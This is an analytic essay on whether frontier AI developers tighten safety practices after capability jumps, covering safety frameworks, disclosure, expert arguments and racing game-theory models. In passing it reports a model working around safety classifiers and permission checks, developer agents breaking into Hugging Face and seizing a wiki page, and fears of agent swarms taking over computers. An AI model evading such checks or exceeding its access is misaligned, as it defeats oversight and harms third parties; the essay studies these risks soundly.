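# Have frontier AI developers tightened safety practices after capability jumps?

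## What counts as a capability jump and as a tighter safety practice

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, followed closely by Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also grades DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from China and Mistral from Europe. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's AI transparency law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates.

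Frontier AI developers still make most decisions about the safety of their models themselves. The caution hypothesis, which some people in the field expect to hold, is that developers tighten safety practices because they perceive their own systems as powerful. Testing it requires some knowledge of how models are developed, since a developer can be careful or careless at several stages.

### From training run to release

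A model starts as a large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, lists the sources of the model's training material as the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. At this stage the developer decides whether to start the run, what to leave out of the text, and how well to guard the weights against theft.

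Two later Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, show why the weights matter so much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that their weights are identical. They differ in their safeguards, which block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks in Fable. Fable is open to general use, while Mythos is open only to vetted users. A thief who copied the weights could run them on other machines without those safeguards.

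Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, people or software score the results, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. Many of the tasks now involve running code, so a model can affect real computers before its training is over. The developer has to choose how strictly to isolate those computers, how closely to watch the model and when to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold at the time.

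Throughout training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and tests them for dangerous abilities. Some of these tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

The company's own staff then begin to use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Such a system often has fewer safeguards than the public version and far more access. It may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch training runs. The company therefore has to decide what to check before giving staff access. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal infrastructure, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before widespread internal use began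 on February 24, 2026.

Release is the last stage, and it can be gradual. In a staged release, the developer first offers a model to a few users or in a weaker form, then widens access later. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partner organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. With a major release, developers usually publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use.

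### Rules that developers write in advance

Since September 2023, developers have also published rules for these decisions, known as safety frameworks. A safety framework states which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

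Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each kind of danger, High and Critical. It must have safeguards against misuse in place before deploying a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. In August 2026 OpenAI had not shown that Astra, a model still in development, met this definition, but it concluded that it could not rule this out. It therefore tightened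 security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. As of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

A new model counts as a capability jump if its developer or outside testers judge that its abilities clearly exceed the previous trend or cross a danger threshold. A model can do one without the other. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend but that the model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

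Comparing models with a trend works badly when progress is speeding up. If every new model falls on a steepening curve, none exceeds the trend, however much it improves on the one before. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Mythos Preview scored near the ceiling on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company was left with noisy trend lines and its staff's impressions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reached a similar conclusion about public models in November.

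With those cautions, the hypothesis predicts that after a jump, a developer will hold models longer before release, test them more, secure the weights better or adopt stricter rules than it did before, and that it will do so because of the jump. Unchanged practices would count against the hypothesis, and looser ones would count against it more heavily. The hypothesis would also be weaker if developers tightened just as much after models that were not jumps, since that would suggest a general growth in safety work.

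The hardest part is showing that a developer tightened its safety practices because of a capability jump. A developer may delay a model because a government ordered it to, because it cannot yet serve the model to many customers, or because an accident frightened it. Timing helps to tell these apart, as do the reasons a company gives, though the company has an interest in which reasons people believe. The clearest evidence would be a developer that tightened its practices before any incident and without any rule requiring it.

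Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview comes fairly close. The company attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking abilities and added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. OpenAI's slowdown in August is harder to classify. The company attributed it to both the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training in response to the break-in and added further security restrictions because of the evidence about Astra. If that is right, only the restrictions count toward the caution hypothesis.

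All of these measures are reactive caution, meaning that a developer adopts them only after it has seen a danger in a model or an incident. The caution hypothesis is about why developers act, not when, so a developer's actions could support it every time and still come too late.

### Effort, danger and promises

"More careful" has several meanings, and a company can improve on one while slipping on another.

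The simplest measure of tighter practice is absolute effort, meaning how many tests a developer runs, how many people it assigns to safety, and how much computing power it gives up for safety. OpenAI clearly did more by this measure in August 2026. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, but it then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at or above the level of Sol, Astra's predecessor. It estimated that this monitoring would take roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

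Absolute safety effort tends to rise at any growing company, so it is a weak test. Effort relative to the danger is what matters to everyone else. If a developer doubles its safeguards while its models become four times as dangerous, its relative effort has halved. Nobody can measure this reliably, but developers' own risk ratings give a rough idea of the result. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning that it behaved most nearly as the company intended, and gave it protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as strong as earlier ones. It still rated the risk from misaligned behavior as "very low, but higher than for previous models." In September the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from very low to low, despite the added safeguards. It attributed the change to reduced certainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the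 higher rating does not measure how much more dangerous the models had become.

Promises and conduct also need to be assessed separately. A company can publish a stricter policy and change little, and the Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that several developers' safety rhetoric was ahead of their behavior. A company can also do more than its policy demands, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own framework required the Astra slowdown. Both cases involved a delay to a model with strong hacking abilities, but they are evidence of different things. Anthropic's decision shows how a company used its discretion, and it did not bind Anthropic to make the same choice next time. OpenAI's is evidence about whether a company follows a written rule when doing so delays a release.

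### Why the public record misleads

Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from the developers, who choose what to publish. In September 2026, Fortune reported on an incident that OpenAI had kept private, in which a group of its agents took control of a page on a German wiki.

Outside assessors see more than the public does, but they do not control how much of it is published. This is true even of embedded evaluators, who have ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. METR had extensive non-public data when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which may be a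 good safety reason. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

The terms of access also vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), under an agreement that let any company withdraw silently partway through. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some judgment calls, including which redactions it contested. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a narrower assessment that autumn, for which Anthropic could veto publication altogether but made no redactions.

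Outsiders can see little of unreleased models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published the model's system card. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper point out that when a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers probe it and rivals scrutinize it. None of this happens with internal use. Companies also tend to modify internal systems continuously, so there may be no clear version that separates the period before a capability jump from the period after it.

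California's law makes only a little of this public. Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a model available to third parties. Large developers must also send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default, but the public has no right to request them. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

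It is hard to know whether this secrecy makes developers look more or less careful than they are, because it hides any decision to shelve a dangerous model as well as any careless in-house use of one.

The developer also often decides whether a jump has happened. Anthropic's policy calls for a fresh discussion of risk when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. It also interprets its own thresholds. In the Mythos Preview card, the company conceded that on a very literal reading of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people it worried about. It thought this reading missed the real danger, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's August *Risk Report*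 (2026) lists updated versions of that threshold and the one for automated AI research. Kwon and Casper note that European rules also let developers determine which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment.

Outsiders sometimes disagree with a developer about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with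 AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already met this threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A safeguard that the company adopted in September 2026 could therefore count as a response to a jump or as preparation for one, depending on whose date one accepts.

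## The case that developers grow more careful as AI grows powerful

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever explicitly predicted that developers would grow more careful as AI grew more powerful. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to research superhuman AI without selling products along the way. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that people struggle to think about future AI because they cannot imagine it. He thought this was true even of most people who work on AI, since the models they use every day make too many silly mistakes to feel powerful. A model might fix one bug, introduce another, and then bring back the first when the user complains.

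Sutskever expected this to change. He said that once AI starts to feel powerful, all AI companies will approach safety very differently and "become much more paranoid." He also predicted that fierce competitors would start collaborating on safety, and that governments and the public would want to act as AI became more visibly powerful. He expected companies to eventually converge on similar strategies for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

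His early evidence was weak. He mentioned "a first small step" by OpenAI and Anthropic, probably that summer's exercise in which each company tested the other's models. That is a sign of cooperation rather than paranoia, and it required little of either company. He gave no example of paranoia because he expected it to come later. He also did not say whether a paranoid company would delay models, guard them better or stop training them.

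Sutskever made an earlier form of the prediction in an October 2023 TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. He predicted that people would become "unprecedentedly collaborative" out of self-interest, and gave the example of the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading AI companies had begun to cooperate. He expected behavior to change with each generation of models, as the people who run AI companies experienced what the new systems could do.

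If people become careful only after they have seen powerful AI, then developers who hold models back delay that caution. Sutskever told Patel that for this reason he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and that this might change his company's plans.

### A promise of caution later

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already made a similar promise in February 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that OpenAI was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company would act as if the risks were existential. It would keep releasing stronger models for now so that society could adjust gradually, but would "significantly change" this plan if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits. Altman also thought that developers would probably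 need to slow down together at critical moments.

The statement gave no criteria for when any of this would happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the statement to a promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He asked whether such a moment would be easy to notice, and whether a company that profits from waiting would ever decide it had come.

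He also tried to reconstruct the best reasons for waiting. If a careful company is two years ahead of careless ones, it can use that lead to study weak models now or dangerous ones later, and the later research would be more valuable. Rapid progress now might exhaust the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress would depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and conspicuous. It might also bring the first frightening accident sooner, leaving more time between that accident and AI that could cause a catastrophe.

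Alexander doubted all of this. Leads in AI had not lasted, since at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. The race had also left less time before superintelligence. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, though he suspected this was an overreaction. The plan also required companies that were racing in 2023 to start behaving responsibly when the stakes and possible profits were much higher.

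### Why people may do better than forecasters expect

There is a more general reason to expect people to act late but effectively. Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Before the year 2000, many people expected computers to fail because of how they stored dates, but programmers fixed enough of them in time.

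Schubert gave two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Forecasters also confuse predictions with warnings, and a frightening prediction may lead people to prevent what it describes.

Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He quoted Schubert's comment that people would react more strongly to harm from AI than to an oil spill, since an oil spill does not make them expect worse ones every year. Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported this, because President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, and leading scientists had warned of extinction while AI was still fairly harmless. But his evidence is mostly about governments and public debate rather than developers. President Trump also revoked the order in January 2025.

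Schubert claimed only that people sleepwalk into disaster less often than forecasters think. Commenters on his essay offered the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as cases where people did. One pointed out that settling the matter would take a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to collect. In response, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

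- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- The danger is hard to observe.
- It is visible but does not seem urgent enough to override other concerns.
- Conflict, or the temptation to let others bear the cost, prevents joint action.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

He suggested AGI as a possible example of a hard-to-observe danger. Speed and conflict are at least as worrying for AI, because models now improve within months and developers compete. He warned that optimistic forecasts can also be self-defeating if people prepare less because of them.

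### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly become more cautious as models have improved. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for developers to slow down in making models more capable. He wrote that this proposal made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He argued that models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them could teach researchers little about alignment risks. Current models can do both, he wrote, so researchers can learn from them, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

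Two developments had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

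The faster progress is the kind of cause the caution hypothesis predicts, but the break-in was an accident at a competitor. Amodei's reasoning also differs from Sutskever's. Sutskever thought developers were careless because they could not imagine powerful AI. In Amodei's account, a developer could foresee the danger and still be right to wait, because time spent on safety is more useful when there are dangerous models to study.

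This account of 2023 is open to dispute. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to that year were already fully occupied with existing models and wanted to understand them before the next ones came out. One thought that speeding ahead had made sense five years earlier, when there was little worth experimenting on, but no longer did. A slowdown in 2023 would also have delayed the dangerous models of 2026. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn more from a year of work on today's models, but an extra year earlier could still have been valuable.

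These arguments share a structure that none of their authors sets out in full:

1. AI's power becomes visible before it becomes catastrophic.
2. The people who see it are able to act.
3. They expect to bear the harm themselves if they do not.
4. Their rivals see the same thing and respond alike.

A single developer could become more careful without the last of these. It would then have to accept falling behind.

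### Is the danger visible early enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would never get a clear signal to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when they began to cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

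Yudkowsky concluded that the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, and that people could dispute every sign of it until it existed.

His reasons were partly historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If a field's leading experts can be this wrong, others are unlikely to foresee a breakthrough.

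He also argued that AI researchers use a misleading test. They will believe that AGI is close when their work stops feeling difficult, but companies pay their best engineers to do whatever is still difficult. Impressive results do not settle whether AGI is close either. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Sutskever's remark that AI's mistakes keep it from feeling powerful is consistent with this argument, since Yudkowsky would expect the mistakes to keep reassuring people until very late.

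Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, wrote the main reply to Yudkowsky, *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She argued that people's willingness to act often grows gradually, as evidence builds up and respected people speak out. The world took precautions over the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering without any single moment at which worry became acceptable. A commenter on the essay answered that this does not refute Yudkowsky, because alarms may be rare for most risks and their absence may still do a lot of harm.

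Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Experts still disagree about how soon the most powerful systems will arrive. In November, Patel hosted a discussion between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Yudkowsky predicted this sort of late disagreement. But both researchers thought the situation already called for a serious plan, so they did not need to agree on dates to be alarmed.

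Developers also need less shared understanding of a danger to act than a whole society does, because an executive who sees a frightening test result can respond without convincing the public. OpenAI, for example, paused some training in August 2026 while outsiders were still arguing about how dangerous its models were. The evidence now favors the view that developers can see some danger before a catastrophe. It is much less certain how far in advance they can see it, and Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months leaves little time to invent new safeguards.

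### Can the people who see it act, and do they want to?

In November 2026, Parekh's *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* relayed an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, and some debated whether to train new ones at all. This supports Sutskever's prediction about how AI would come to feel to the people building it. But the people who see the danger first often don't make the decisions, and their fear changes nothing unless executives share it or need them to stay.

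The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026) reported in September that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high." Someone can believe this and still work at a frontier developer, perhaps in the hope of making its models safer.

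Executives can stop a training run, but seeing a danger does not give a company the skill to deal with it. Yudkowsky proposed a "law of continued failure," under which an organization careless enough to cause an obvious disaster is usually not competent enough to correct itself afterward. Airlines are a counterexample. As Patel told Sutskever, flying became much safer because engineers noticed failures and corrected them. That process depends on the rest of the industry surviving each crash, so it is less reassuring about a failure that nobody could reverse.

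Governments could act where companies cannot, but some AI executives expect them to wait for a disaster. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays another Axios report, from October, which said that executives at AI companies were preparing for public revolt after a large AI-related disaster, most likely a cyberattack. They thought that no regulation could pass before then, and they wanted to influence the rules that would follow. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable. If the executives are right, AI's visible power alone will not move governments in the way that Sutskever expected.

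Developers have a personal stake in avoiding the worst outcomes. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all," and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This is strong evidence that some developers expect to suffer the harm, but it is also evidence that this expectation does not make them stop. A developer that thinks others will build dangerous AI anyway may believe that holding back would do little for its own safety.

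The incentive is even weaker for smaller disasters, because a developer generally keeps most of the profit from a risky model while others bear much of the damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was another company, although OpenAI was embarrassed and California later sued it.

### The Race to the Top

The weakest part of the argument is the hope that rivals will respond alike. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), Parekh compared what the leaders of AI companies had published about the technology's dangers. American leaders had written a series of essays, but he found no equivalent from China, whose companies he described as pragmatically continuing to release products. Public essays are a poor guide to private beliefs, and Chinese executives may have reasons not to write them. But if Chinese developers do not share the fear, a plan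 that depends on every developer having it will fail.

Amodei has long had a different mechanism in mind, which he calls the Race to the Top. In this race, a careful company makes safety something companies compete on, so rivals copy its practices to keep up, whether or not they are afraid.

Amodei's fullest account, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), begins with hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. He compared the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through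 many separate decisions that nobody coordinates.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete intensely for a small number of researchers. The evidence for it is mostly Amodei's testimony. He did not name the practices that recruits mentioned or the rivals that adopted them, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves its competitors. Recruits can also reward only what they can see, so a rival could win them back with a well-written policy or a larger safety team, without slowing development.

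Amodei also acknowledged that a company has more influence on others when it leads the field, but that leading makes the field move faster. A rival may copy both its safety methods and its pace. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had made many mistakes but believed its record justified the strategy overall.

Amodei does not expect the Race to the Top to slow the industry by itself. A company that slows down loses its position if others do not follow, so rivals have less reason to copy a slowdown than any other practice. In September, Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, a commitment that rivals could copy without giving up much. But to limit the pace of progress, Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to act together, with government support where the law was an obstacle, and by November he was proposing legislation.

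## The case that competition loosens safety practices

Amodei wants developers to slow down together because a company that slows down alone falls behind. People who doubt the caution hypothesis use the same fact to argue that developers can see the danger and sincerely fear it, yet still cut back on safety because each expects a less careful rival to overtake it. If they are right, more fear will have little effect on safety practices while the race continues.

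### A model of the race

The best-known version of this argument is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

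A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

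The results depend on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all choose s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which falls to zero once µ reaches en.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The overall risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while µ is below en − e + 1. Above that it is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n).
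- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more precautions the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The overall risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) while µ is below e. Above that, one adds (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n).

In an example with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, and the stronger team wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises to 40%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses 0.3 because its lead is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

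The first row below shows the risks that the formulas give for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities the teams could have. The other rows show the risks for a different number of teams or level of enmity.

| µ = 1.5 | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

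More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival has more reason to take risks.

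### How well the model fits today's developers

Parts of the model describe frontier developers well. Precautions take time and computing power, a few companies compete closely, and all of them would suffer if one caused a catastrophe. A revision to Anthropic's safety policy resembles the model's rule that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quoted the company's promise to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

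Other assumptions fit actual AI development badly. Developers release models every few months, watch one another and change course, rather than choosing a safety level once and racing to a single finish. A developer in second place can also cause a disaster.

These differences matter most for the result about knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Restraint is harder to sustain in their model when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This result is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. It probably fits AI companies better, since they can react to what they learn.

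The 2013 model also leaves out one way that racing reduces safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. They therefore know less about safety at every level of capability, even if each company devotes the same share of its effort to safety research.

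The model's most important assumption for the caution hypothesis is that teams already know the danger. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.3 knows it is accepting a 70% chance of disaster if it wins, so it would learn nothing from a frightening new AI system. Sutskever, by contrast, thinks developers are careless because they cannot yet imagine powerful AI. Real developers are uncertain about the danger, and the model does not rule out that they would change their behavior if they learned more about it.

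*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some evidence about how people behave when they know the danger. In an experiment by Domingos and Han, two players repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. The player who got furthest won a large prize but might then lose everything. If the winner had always chosen unsafe development, the chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

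In a simulation of how strategies would spread through a population, the most common strategy became more restrained each time the risk rose. Human players responded less to risk, and the main comparison, between the 60% and 90% versions of the game, found no clear difference in their behavior. An exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. Players of a short game are a poor guide to executives, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people focused on a rival will become more careful in proportion to the danger.

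### Power also raises the prize

Sutskever expected developers to become more afraid as AI's power became visible, but that power also makes AI more valuable to whoever gets it first. Amodei called this a trap in a January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as writing that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. He estimated that trillions of dollars a year are at stake. Altman has likewise said that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things," according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*.

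The racing model can show how the two effects interact, although Armstrong and colleagues did not use it this way. Enmity (e) is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a developer values winning at 100, losing at 0 and disaster at −100. Then e is 100/200, or 0.5. With two teams that know only their own capabilities, and µ still at 1.5, the risk of disaster is 33%.

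Suppose a more powerful generation of AI arrives. If it only makes disaster twice as bad, e falls to 0.33 and the risk falls to 26%, as the caution hypothesis predicts. If it only doubles the value of winning, e rises to 0.67 and the risk rises to 40%. If it does both, e stays at 0.5 and the risk stays at 33%, so developers would behave exactly as before despite being more afraid.

Researchers who study rivalry between countries disagree about whether it makes them more or less cautious about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, because an AI that nobody controls may be much worse for a country than losing the race.

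*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much the prize contributes to the risk when companies race. Its model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

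In this model, each lab has three reasons to hurry: it prefers to be paid sooner, bears only part of the harm that its speed adds, and wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. The first two are too weak to explain such a fast race. At racing speed, another month of delay would greatly reduce risk, and a lab with only those two motives would accept the delay in exchange for less than a tenth of that reduction. Gan attributes the rest of the speed to the prize.

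This result is less impressive than it sounds because Gan assumed the speed of the race and then adjusted the pull of the prize until the labs would choose that speed. He therefore attributed to the prize whatever the other two motives didn't explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe to 25%, the share of the excess risk he attributed to the prize fell from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The model is more useful for showing how little a single developer can do. If one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

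Fudenberg and Koh give the caution hypothesis more support. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms risk a disaster whenever AI gets ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and two selfish firms can restrain themselves without government help. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do.

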